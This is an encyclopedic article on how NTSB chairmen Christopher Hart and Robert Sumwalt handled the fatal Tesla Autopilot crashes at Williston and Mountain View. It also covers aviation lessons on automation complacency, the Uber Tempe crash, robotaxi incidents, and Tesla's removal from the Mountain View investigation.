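# NTSB chairs Christopher Hart and Robert Sumwalt on vehicle automation

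## The two chairs, their agency and the two Tesla crashes

Christopher Hart and Robert Sumwalt are American accident investigators who each chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Hart was chairman in 2016, when the agency began investigating the first known fatal crash of a car under automated control, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance package. Sumwalt was chairman when the board voted on the cause of that crash in 2017 and when it voted on a second fatal Autopilot crash in 2020.

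Both men were pilots, and people in aviation already knew that humans are bad at supervising machines that seldom fail. The agency's investigators then found the same problem on the highway. Drivers stopped watching the road, some because their minds wandered and some on purpose. Investigators call this loss of vigilance automation complacency, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists it among the recurring findings of the agency's work on partly automated cars. An NTSB chairman cannot order a carmaker to do anything, so much of the job is explaining in public what went wrong and pressing others to act.

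Neither man opposed the technology. Hart wrote in 2017 that automation could eventually save tens of thousands of lives a year by replacing the driver, and Sumwalt also spoke of saving tens of thousands of lives in a statement carried by Automotive Fleet that September. They worried about the period before then, when cars would do most of the driving but still need a person to watch. In his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), Sumwalt complained that federal effort had gone mostly to the driverless vehicles of the future, although the partly automated ones already on the road were the more immediate concern. The board was still examining crashes of partly automated vehicles on March 31, 2026, when Jennifer Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* introduced a meeting about two more deadly collisions. In each, according to the NTSB, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in partial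 automation had run into a stationary vehicle at highway speed.

### What the NTSB and NHTSA can do

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It has up to five board members. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The chairmanship is a separate two-year appointment that needs its own confirmation. At the end of a major investigation, the members vote on findings, a "probable cause" (the formal statement of why the accident happened) and safety recommendations, which the companies and agencies that receive them may decline.

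The NTSB's rules also keep it from assigning fault when it determines a probable cause, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The Associated Press (2017) described investigators as dividing the blame for the first Tesla crash between two drivers, but "blame" was the news agency's word.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards and can compel a manufacturer to recall a defective car, while the states register vehicles and license drivers. Carmakers develop and test a new system and decide for themselves when to sell it. NHTSA may write a standard once the system has matured, usually long after it was introduced. Electronic stability control, which helps a skidding car keep its grip, went on sale in the 1990s but became compulsory on new light vehicles only in September 2011. Autopilot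 was early in this process, and no federal performance standard covered partial automation or how a car checks that its driver is paying attention.

### Hart and Sumwalt in office

Hart has degrees in aerospace engineering from Princeton and in law from Harvard, and he is a pilot with commercial, multi-engine and instrument ratings. The NTSB's biography, *Christopher A. Hart*, also lists him as a former deputy administrator of NHTSA, the regulator his board would later criticize for inaction. He first sat on the NTSB from 1990 to 1993 and returned in 2009. He became acting chairman on April 26, 2014 and was sworn in as chairman on March 17, 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hart Sworn in as NTSB Chair* (2015). METRO Magazine's *Christopher A. Hart ends tenure as NTSB chairman* (2017) reported that his term as chairman ended on March 15, 2017, but he stayed on as a member.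 McMahon (2018), in *Christopher Hart to Leave NTSB*, gave his last day as January 31, 2018. Hart then founded a consultancy whose work includes the safety of motor vehicle automation, and he has spoken since leaving the board as a private adviser.

Sumwalt flew for 32 years, 24 of them with Piedmont Airlines and US Airways. He also led the human factors and training group of the main American pilots' union. Human factors is the study of how people perceive and operate machines, and how to design machines accordingly. He joined the NTSB in August 2006. According to ISHN's *Robert L. Sumwalt III, becomes 14th NTSB Chairman* (2017), he became acting chairman on March 31, 2017, and according to Auburn University's *Honorable Robert Sumwalt*, he was sworn in as chairman on August 10, 2017.

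Sumwalt therefore chaired the board meetings on both crashes, on September 12, 2017 and February 25, 2020. Hart attended the first as one of four members, and both men signed its findings. Hart had left the board two years before the second meeting, so he had no part in the 2020 findings.

### Partial automation, automated driving and the design domain

Engineers and regulators grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 drawn up by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. At the time of these crashes, Autopilot was a Level 2 system. It combined adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and brakes for slower traffic ahead, with a lane-keeping function that Tesla calls Autosteer.

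Engineers call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system. It performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. A taxi that carries a passenger across town with nobody at the wheel has one.

Those stated conditions are the operational design domain: the kinds of road, speeds, weather and light in which a system is meant to work. A country highway where a tractor can pull out of a farm lane is outside the domain of a system built for freeways, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps, even if the highway looks straight and empty.

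The public and some of the press blurred these distinctions. Automotive Fleet described the 2016 crash as the first fatal one in the country to involve an autonomous car, though the car was not autonomous by the SAE scale. Sumwalt opened the 2017 meeting by insisting that no self-driving car was on sale. In February 2020, the Associated Press quoted him telling owners of partly automated cars that "you do not own a self-driving car".

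### Williston, Florida, May 7, 2016

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old technology company owner from Ohio, finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, on a Saturday afternoon and set off in his 2015 Tesla Model S shortly before 4 p.m. The following account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

Brown drove first on a two-lane state road with no divider and then on US Highway 27A, which has two lanes each way and a wide median but also intersections and private driveways. Tesla's manual described Autosteer as a feature for highways and limited-access roads, to be used with both hands on the wheel. The software enforced little of this, and Autopilot would run on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla's software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, where Autopilot would have let Brown travel at up to 90 mph.

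The car measured torque on the steering wheel as a measure of the driver's attention, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. Above 45 mph, a driver could keep his hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before a written warning appeared on the instrument panel. If he ignored it, the car sounded a chime, then a louder chime and displayed a final message, then slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence, and he could do this as often as he liked.

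Brown's trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was active for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest it went without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The written warning appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times, but the second chime never sounded.

About six minutes before the crash, the car slowed almost to a stop. Brown took over and then switched Autosteer back on. He raised the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The car recorded no further action from him after that.

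At 4:36 p.m., near the town of Williston, an oncoming truck with a refrigerated trailer turned left across Brown's side of the highway toward a local road. The day was clear and dry, and the sun was high behind the Tesla. The investigators calculated that from the crest of the slope, 1,132 feet away, the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, enough time for either to have prevented the collision. Brown did not brake or steer, and neither did the car. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on but did not activate, because Tesla had not designed them to recognize a vehicle crossing the car's path. Through model year 2016, none of the dozen or so manufacturers and several suppliers that NHTSA asked had an emergency braking system designed for crossing traffic.

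The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and ran on for about 910 feet through a culvert and two fences before it struck a utility pole. Brown died. The truck driver was unhurt, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield. His blood contained traces of marijuana, but the investigators could not tell whether it had impaired him. They also could not establish why Brown was inattentive. They found no sign that he was using a phone or computer, but two of his devices were too damaged to examine conclusively.

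The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Although Autopilot had worked as Tesla built it, the board named its operational design as a contributing factor because the design had "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that went against Tesla's own guidance. Based on that finding, the board made recommendations to Tesla, five other carmakers and NHTSA. In a concurring statement that Sumwalt joined, Hart drew on airline accidents to argue that carmakers had given too little thought to the human driver.

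### Mountain View, California, March 23, 2018

Walter Huang, whom KQED identified as a 38-year-old Apple software engineer, was driving a 2017 Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 on a Friday morning. He was in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was an exit to State Route 85, and a paved wedge called a gore separated it from the main road. A concrete barrier began at the far end of the gore, behind a crash attenuator, a steel cushion that collapses to absorb an impact. Another car had hit the attenuator eleven days earlier, and nobody had repaired it.

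Autopilot had been on continuously for 18 minutes 55 seconds. According to the NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018), the car had given Huang two written alerts and one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the agency reported none in the final moments. The cruise control was set to 75 mph in a 65 mph zone, but a slower vehicle ahead was holding the Tesla to about 64 mph.

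Graham (2023), in *Is Automated Driving Part of a Safe System Approach?*, a slide presentation by a later member of the board, reconstructs the last eight seconds:

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to the attenuator | What the car recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds | 64.3 mph | 748 feet | Following a vehicle 84 feet ahead |
| 5.9 seconds | 64.1 mph | 560 feet | Steering 5.6 degrees left; no hands on the wheel |
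| 3.9 seconds | 61.9 mph | 375 feet | No vehicle ahead; starting to accelerate; no hands on the wheel |
| Impact | 70.8 mph | 0 | No braking or evasive steering |

The acceleration was normal cruise control behavior. Autosteer had taken the car out of its lane and into the gore, where there was no slower vehicle ahead, so the cruise control began to bring the car back up toward 75 mph. The impact spun the Tesla and tore off its front end, and it then collided with two other cars. Bystanders pulled Huang out before fire engulfed the vehicle, but he died in the hospital.

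ABC7 News reported, citing the agency's documents, that Autopilot had steered toward the same place on earlier trips and that Huang had taken the wheel to stay in his lane.

The board met on the case on February 25, 2020, nearly two years after it had removed Tesla as a formal party to the investigation. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as, first, Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and, second, Huang's failure to respond. The board attributed that failure to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application". Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash. The board also found that the broken attenuator had made Huang's injuries worse, and faulted the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the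 damage and the state transportation department for being slow to repair such equipment.

At Williston another driver's mistake came first and Tesla's design was only a contributing factor, whereas at Mountain View no other driver did anything wrong. Huang was also on a freeway, US-101, the kind of road for which Tesla's manual recommended Autosteer. Software that confined Autopilot to freeways would have kept it off on US-27A, so Brown would have had to steer for himself, but it would have made no difference to Huang. His protection depended on the car detecting that he had stopped watching the road, and in the final minute before the crash it detected his hands on the steering wheel for 34 seconds.

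## What aviation teaches about automated cars, and where the comparison fails

Hart was worried about automation several years before Tesla released Autopilot. In slides from August 2011, when he was the board's vice chairman, Hart (2011) listed two future safety concerns, automation and personal electronic devices. Huang's crash at Mountain View involved both.

On June 30, 2016, less than eight weeks after Brown's death, Hart spoke about self-driving cars at the National Press Club's *NPC Luncheon with Christopher Hart* (2016). "There will be fatal crashes, that's for sure," he said, according to the Fort Worth Business Press' *NTSB chief sees deadly transition to life-saving driverless cars*, but he thought work on the cars should continue. Transport Topics' *NTSB Chairman Hart Upbeat About Automated Vehicles* reported his estimate that automation could save "many, if not most" of the 32,000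 people then dying on American roads each year.

Hart's optimism rested on a NHTSA statistic that ties more than 90 percent of crashes to driver error. But the statistic records only the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, and NHTSA cautioned against reading it as the cause. Hart himself said the idea of removing driver error by removing the driver was simplistic. In a blog post based on the speech, covered in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB's Chair*, he quoted James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, on how designers of automation create "opportunities for new error types". People still design, build and maintain the car and the road. A driver's mistake usually affects one vehicle, but a mistake in design or maintenance may affect several and is harder to find.

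Hart's usual example was the crash of a driverless shuttle train at Miami International Airport. In an August 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review (*Fully Autonomous Cars Are Unlikely, Says America's Top Transportation Safety Official*), he said the train had collided with another train. He repeated this in a 2017 article (Hart, in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*), but in its 2019 sequel he said the train hit a wall (Hart, in *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*).

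*Miami International Airport, Automated People Mover Train Collision with Passenger Terminal Wall* (NTSB, 2011) confirms that the train hit a wall. On November 28, 2008, it came into the station at about 20 mph without slowing. The train had no operator, though a technician was riding in the front car in case it lost power between stations. He and five passengers were hurt. A crystal in the module that controlled the train's normal stop had failed. A backup system should then have braked the train, but maintenance technicians had installed a jumper wire that disabled it. Hart called this a simple maintenance error. The board also faulted the maintenance contractor for giving its technicians no specific procedures for disabling such equipment while passengers were riding, and the airport authority and the state for supervising the system poorly.

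### Three ways automation goes wrong

According to Hart's 2017 article, aviation began by automating whatever it could. The industry learned from experience that this did not always produce the best combination of human and machine, and moved to what he calls "human-centric" automation, which takes account of how people will use the equipment. He thought carmakers were still at the earlier stage.

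He gave three reasons why automation may not perform as intended: its designers neglected human factors, it encounters circumstances they did not foresee, or it breaks. In each case the operator is badly placed to help, because the system is too complex to understand fully and so reliable that the operator may never have seen the problem before, even in training.

Hart's example of neglected human factors is the 2013 crash of an airliner at San Francisco International Airport. The day was clear, but the radio signal that guides airplanes down at the right angle was out of service. The pilot usually let the autopilot fly the approach, and his manual skills had faded. He was also new to the airplane and thought the automatic throttle was holding his speed when it was not. The airplane came in too low and slow and hit the seawall short of the runway. Pilots call an accurate grasp of what the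 automation is doing "mode awareness", and Hart argued that when pilots lose it, the design is often partly responsible.

His example of unforeseen circumstances was Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. The airplane had three heated pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, so that it could lose one safely. Near thunderstorms at 37,000 feet, ice blocked all three. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the protection against stalling all shut off. The captain was on a rest break. The two less experienced pilots at the controls had never flown by hand at that altitude, even in a simulator, because rules required the autopilot there. They responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died.

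Hart's example of undetected failure comes from the Washington subway. On June 22, 2009, a train stopped near Fort Totten station, and the automatic control system stopped detecting it. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a faulty track circuit was producing a false signal that looked valid, so the system treated the track as empty and commanded the next train to travel at 55 mph. The trains collided 48 seconds later, cutting power to the track. The operator of the moving train pressed the emergency brake too late, and she and eight passengers died. Hart wrote that an alarm had sounded in the control center, where the same alarm went off several hundred times a day.

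In 2005, the same kind of fault had already caused two near-collisions at another subway station, and the transit agency had devised a better test for it. None of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about the test. The board listed the agency's lack of a safety culture among the contributing causes.

Hart used a rail accident because he could find few aviation accidents that began with an automation breakdown. He concluded that engineers find it easier to make automation reliable than to design it for its users or for surprises. He repeated the point in *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (Hart 2021), setting aside the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which he thought arguably came from bad design rather than failure. (He had led an international review of how the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, certified that airplane.) His categories overlap. Air France 447 could count as a sensor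 failure, and he elsewhere treats faded skill, which contributed to the San Francisco accident, as a drawback of automation that works.

### The trouble with automation that works

At Williston, Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it to, and Brown still stopped watching the road. Hart's explanation is that people who use a reliable machine learn from experience that it needs no help. In his words, "infallibility over time often generates expectations of continued infallibility". A driver who has to correct the car every minute stays alert and in practice, but one who has to correct it once a month gets neither practice nor reminders, and has to take over at the worst moment. Improving the system can therefore make the driver worse at supervising it, until the car no longer needs a driver at all.

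On many American subways, the train starts, stops and keeps its distance automatically, and the operator's main task is to close the doors. Hart also wondered whether people with so little to do would take pride in the job and stay professional about it.

Later evidence from cars fits his account. Homendy, the current NTSB chair, said that drivers using automated systems are much more likely than others to look at phones or dashboard screens (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). Some may have switched the system on so they could look at a phone, so the comparison does not prove that automation made them careless. But the NTSB (2026) also concluded that overreliance on Ford's hands-free system contributed to both fatal Mustang crashes it had investigated. Ford's system also monitors its drivers, which makes it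 harder to treat complacency as a problem only at Tesla.

### What does not carry over

Hart never thought carmakers could simply copy the airlines. Pilots train on their automation before they use it and retrain when it changes, but Hart wrote that carmakers must assume drivers will get no training and will not read the manual.

Flight simulators are so realistic that a pilot can qualify on an airplane without having flown it, and designers use them to see where pilots have trouble with new equipment before it goes into service. Streets and drivers vary too much to simulate this well, so Hart concluded that developers have to test driverless cars in traffic, among people who have not agreed to take part.

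Aviation software also stays the same until its designers change it. Carmakers send out revisions frequently, and each can alter the car's behavior or interact badly with the existing software. Hart expected artificial intelligence to make this worse, because a system that learns from experience could gradually stop behaving as its driver expects. In practice, carmakers generally train the software themselves and send out the result as an update, but drivers still face much the same problem, because the car may behave differently than it did last week.

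The hardest difference to remove is that carmakers compete on safety. Airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, so they can tell each other what went wrong. Hart credited this kind of voluntary cooperation with an 80 percent fall in the US airline fatality rate since the mid-1990s. He still wanted carmakers to compete on safety, because buyers who look for safety ratings help good equipment spread. He suggested uniform minimum standards, with companies competing over how best to meet them.

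A decade later the problem remains. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, failed to detect her underneath and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Bauranov argues in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) that every robotaxi company should have studied the case. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a robotaxi from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, hit a metal barrier while turning and also tried to pull over.

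Cruise had left the dragging out of its crash report, which strengthens the case Hart made in 2016 for event recorders in cars, like the "black boxes" in airliners. He wanted investigators to learn what the automation had done right as well as wrong, and he wanted drivers' privacy strictly protected. The Miami train had no recorder, so investigators estimated its speed from security video. Sumwalt agreed with Hart about recorders and told the Senate that the Williston crash had shown the need for better ones in automated vehicles.

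### One failure in a billion

In his August 2016 interview, Hart proposed borrowing a rule from airplane certification. A manufacturer needs no backup for a part, such as the main spar of a wing, if its failure is less likely than one in a billion. Otherwise, the airplane must be able to survive the failure. Hart did not give a unit for "one in a billion", but FAA guidance for aircraft systems uses flight hours. Under his proposal for cars, a carmaker would have to show either a "less than X likelihood of failure" or a fail-safe. He left X for the federal government to choose.

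The number is still useful for scale. Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, put US road deaths at nearly 40,000 a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At an assumed average of 30 mph, driving 100 million miles takes 3.3 million hours, which gives about one death per 2.8 million hours, or 360 per billion hours. At 40 mph, the rate would be 480 per billion hours.

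The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that driving is 360 times more dangerous than the FAA would allow. Engineers apply the aviation figure before an airplane enters service, to one kind of catastrophic failure at a time, and an airplane has many parts that could fail. The road figure counts actual deaths from all causes, including drunk driving, speeding and ice. The aviation figure counts failures rather than deaths, and one failure in an airliner could kill hundreds of people.

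A more basic problem with using a failure rate for cars is that a car can meet a very strict limit on equipment failures and still do the wrong thing in a situation its designers missed. Hart considered this a more likely danger than equipment failure. No part broke when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer at Williston. The car hit the trailer because Tesla had not designed its braking to recognize crossing traffic.

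### Tempe, where the two accounts part

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system, much as a driver supervises Autopilot.

By May, according to MarketScale's *Listen* (2018), Uber had hired Hart to help correct its safety processes. He disclosed the work in his 2019 article, where he called the death a problem "inherent to the development of driverless cars". He argued that responsible companies put a car on the street only once it is very reliable, and that people are poor monitors of reliable machines. Even a good monitor has to look away at times to check a mirror or read a sign, and with enough testing, someone will eventually be in front of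 the car at such a moment. He recommended better training for monitors and better systems to warn them to look up.

Sumwalt's board reached a harsher conclusion, which he described to the Senate in November 2019. He said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her cell phone had distracted her throughout the trip. He added that Uber had assessed its risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, and he traced all of this to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The board listed as further factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's failure to supervise the testing properly.

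Both men blamed complacency, but the facts fit the board's account better. Hart described a monitor who happens to look away at the wrong instant, but the one in the Uber crash had been distracted for the whole trip. He also called such a crash "very foreseeable", which is a reason to expect more of the company. His 2019 article came before the board's findings, but his 2021 article cites the board's report in a footnote and still calls the problem inherent, without mentioning Uber's safety culture. That omission is odd because Hart so often used the example of the Washington subway crash, in which the board had found the same organizational weakness.

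### Hart's doubts and the robotaxis of 2026

In his June 2016 speech, Hart said, "Eventually, we won't need a driver." Two months later, he told MIT Technology Review that he was not confident complete automation would ever arrive and did not expect it soon. He said that some people like to drive and that no programmer could anticipate everything a car might encounter. His examples included a police officer and a construction worker in the road.

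By March 2026 driverless robotaxis were carrying passengers in several major American cities, according to KSL's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*. Hart was wrong if he meant that no car would soon manage without a driver, but he was describing traffic with "no human engagement whatsoever", which has not happened. KSL noted that nobody in the United States could yet buy a fully autonomous car. Hart also underestimated how much companies could do by limiting where their cars go. In 2021 he called it virtually impossible to program a car for the country's 4 million miles of road, but a robotaxi company needs to handle only the streets it serves.

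In his 2021 article, Hart asked the industry what happens if the automation fails, and what happens if it encounters something its designers did not anticipate. He thought the public would probably not accept widespread use of driverless cars until designers could answer both questions. Airliners keep their pilots to handle such situations. In 2009 a crew landed on the Hudson River after birds had wrecked both engines, although none of them had trained for a water landing. An automated feature meant to smooth the flight kept them from raising the nose as far as they wanted. Hart now sits on a National Academies committee on aviation safety. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, the committee's third report, also treats pilots and other workers as an integral part of the safety system. That is the committee's view of aviation, not a statement by Hart about cars.

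Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it is to prepare a car for everything it will meet, even something as common as a bus picking up children. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 robotaxis over the problem, according to Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025). Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully stop the cars from driving past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. The NTSB then opened an investigation centered on Austin, Texas, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

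He had also warned that the industry's standard responses to a failure, pulling over or stopping in the lane, may not always be the safest, and the worst harm in the Cruise robotaxi crash occurred while the car was pulling over.

These incidents don't show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers overall. The experts quoted by Northeastern Global News considered self-driving systems imperfect but a net good, and able to outperform people in many respects. A month later, Zipper (2026) concluded in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know. Deaths are especially hard to compare because the national rate is about one for every 83 million miles driven, so a robotaxi fleet has to cover many times that distance before its record can show much either way.

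## Whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive

Sumwalt opened the board meeting on September 12, 2017 by warning drivers that they could not simply turn the driving over to the systems then on the market, despite "all the messages out there" about autonomous vehicles (Associated Press, 2017). He also criticized Tesla that day. Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017) quotes him as saying that "system safeguards were lacking" and that Autopilot "gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention".

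Reuters (2017) also quoted him as saying that the car's "operational limitations" had played a "major role". That was stronger than the board's formal finding, which listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, secondary to the mistakes of two drivers. His written statement, reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, was more balanced, attributing the crash to a combination of human error and missing safeguards. Tesla replied that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and that it would evaluate the board's recommendations.

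Hart attended the meeting as a member, but the Associated Press's running account has no remarks from him. He put his criticism in a concurring statement he filed two days later. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, and Hart pointed out that US-27A, where Brown died, is arguably a highway. He added that owners who did read the manual might forget it, or might be so impressed by the car that they tried to find out how much more it could do. He also objected to the name "Autopilot" because airline pilots know they still have work to do when the autopilot is on, but "Joe and Suzy Public" might conclude that they don't need to pay attention at all.

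Hart was also troubled that the car halted in its lane when a driver stopped responding. The NTSB had investigated many interstate crashes in which drivers ran into slowed or stopped traffic, often after a mile or two of warning signs, and a stopped Tesla would have no signs behind it. He asked whether stopping was better or worse than letting the car drive on, but did not answer.

### The two recommendations

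The board made two recommendations to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. The first, H-17-41, was to build in safeguards that limit an automated system to the conditions it was designed for. The second, H-17-42, was to find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged, and to alert drivers who are not.

Tesla already had most of what it needed to meet recommendation H-17-41. Its cars used satellite positioning, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs to identify the type of road. On the undivided state road where Brown began his trip, the software limited him to 5 mph over the speed limit. Where it could not detect a limit, it capped cruising speed at 45 mph. Tesla was already using the type of road to limit Autopilot's speed, and the board wanted it to use the type of road to decide whether Autopilot could run at all.

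Tesla would also have had to change how it classified roads. Its software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road despite the cross traffic, so a rule confining Autopilot to preferred roads would still have let Brown use it until he hit the truck.

### What steering torque can and cannot show

Driving is mostly a visual task, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. The NTSB therefore concluded that torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, was a "poor surrogate" for engagement.

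Brown's trip shows how little the car required of him. When it detected his hands on the wheel, they stayed there for about three and a half seconds on average. He usually let the written warning continue until the chime sounded, but never waited for the louder chime. The pattern is consistent with his touching the wheel to stop the warnings and then letting go.

In his 2019 Senate testimony, Sumwalt said there was torque on the wheel for 2 percent of the time Autopilot was in use. The board's own figures come to about 1 percent, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He treated the low figure as a sign of a "highly disengaged driver" and then called the measure misleading. These claims are compatible, because several minutes without a hand on the wheel is good evidence that something is wrong, but drivers can also be inattentive with their hands on the wheel. Huang had his hands on the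 wheel for more than half of his last minute of driving and still did not brake.

The car was also slow to act on what it did detect. Five minutes could pass before the first warning, and at 74 mph a car travels more than six miles in that time. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

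Tesla had tightened its limits in September 2016, a year before the board voted. On preferred roads at speeds above 45 mph, the first warning now came after three minutes if the car was following another vehicle, or two minutes on an open road. A driver who got three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until he restarted the car. Brown, who got seven warnings, would probably have lost it before he reached the truck. But the new rules still depended on steering-wheel torque, and Huang, who died 18 months after the update, got no warning in his last 15 minutes.

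### Sumwalt, Musk and the broken agreement

The NTSB takes help from the companies whose products it investigates. A company with "party status" lends its engineers to the investigation and learns what investigators are finding. In return, it promises not to release or interpret the evidence on its own. The agency needed Tesla's help because only Tesla had the software to read most of the data in its cars.

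Tesla became a party to the Mountain View investigation and soon broke its rules. According to Korosec (2018) in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency*, the company said four days after the crash that it would share no further details for the time being. Three days later, it announced that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the disclosures in a Twitter post reproduced by Fortune (2018). He called the NTSB "an advisory body" and said it would be unsafe for Tesla to hold back critical crash data.

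Sumwalt telephoned Elon Musk on April 6, 2018. He later wrote in a letter to Musk, published by the NTSB (2018), that he had explained the rules on the call and warned that the agency typically removes companies that break them. Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. Sumwalt remembered the call fondly. He told the journalist Faiz Siddiqui, in an interview for the 2025 book *Hubris Maximus*, that he had thought, "I'm talking to Elon Musk."

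On April 10, Tesla gave reporters a statement blaming Huang. The company said the crash could have happened only if he was not watching the road, and that he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot. Sumwalt called the statement incomplete and speculative in his letter.

The two men spoke again on April 11, with Dennis Jones, the NTSB's managing director, listening. Siddiqui gives the fullest account in *Musk’s Fury Over a Tesla Investigation Foreshadowed His War on Washington*, a book excerpt based on Sumwalt's and Jones's memories. Sumwalt said Tesla had violated the agreement. Musk answered that Autopilot prevented more deaths than it caused, so more people would die because of what the NTSB was doing. He also threatened to sue. After 27 minutes he said he did not want Tesla removed. Sumwalt told him it was too late, and the line went dead.

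Sumwalt was less certain when he first described the call in public, a few weeks after it happened. "Best I remember, he hung up on us," he told air safety investigators at a dinner, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hung Up on NTSB Chief in Testy April Call*. In November 2019, during the hearing on Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, he joked that Uber's chief executive had not hung up on him.

Late on April 11, Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the agreement, and the next day the NTSB announced that it had revoked Tesla's status. Tesla then said it had decided to withdraw on Tuesday, April 10, before the second call. If Siddiqui's sources remember correctly, Musk was still asking on Wednesday to stay in the agreement. Sumwalt also wrote in his April 12 letter that he had told Musk of the removal during the call, and Tesla announced its withdrawal after that. Sumwalt described the maneuver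 to Siddiqui as "You can't fire me, I quit."

After the NTSB announced the removal, Tesla made the more serious complaint that the agency had wanted it to keep quiet for 12 to 24 months while releasing partial information itself. In his statement on the removal, quoted by The Truth About Cars (2018), Sumwalt had already said that nothing in the agreement stopped a company from taking "swift and effective measures" against a danger. Tesla could fix its cars whenever it liked, and he urged it to start with the Williston recommendations, but it could not explain the crash before the investigators had. The board's findings support him on this. The board agreed with Tesla that Huang had been distracted, but its statement of cause listed Autopilot's steering first, although Tesla had presented that steering as something Huang should have expected.

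### "Foreseeable misuses"

At the board's February 25, 2020 meeting on Huang's death, Sumwalt made a sharper case, citing a "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology", according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). In engineering, designers are responsible for predictable misuse as well as normal use. Tesla did not have to predict this misuse, because it had already seen a driver in the Williston crash use Autopilot on the wrong kind of road with his hands off the wheel.

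He addressed sellers as well as drivers. In a statement printed in CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020), he said that a company that offers driver assistance is "not selling a self-driving car". He told the meeting that drivers could not read a book, watch a movie, text or play video games at the wheel.

Sumwalt did not excuse Huang either. A thread on a Tesla owners' forum, *Model X Crash on US-101 (Mountain View, CA)*, has rough live captions of part of the meeting. In them, Sumwalt cites the investigation file, saying that Huang's car had swerved toward the barrier about seven times in ten and that Huang had texted a friend about a near miss four days before he died. Sumwalt thought a driver who knew this might at least have looked up at that spot. He concluded that partial automation makes people highly complacent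 and that smartphones can be too addictive to put down. He also faulted Apple, Huang's employer, for having no strict policy against using phones while driving.

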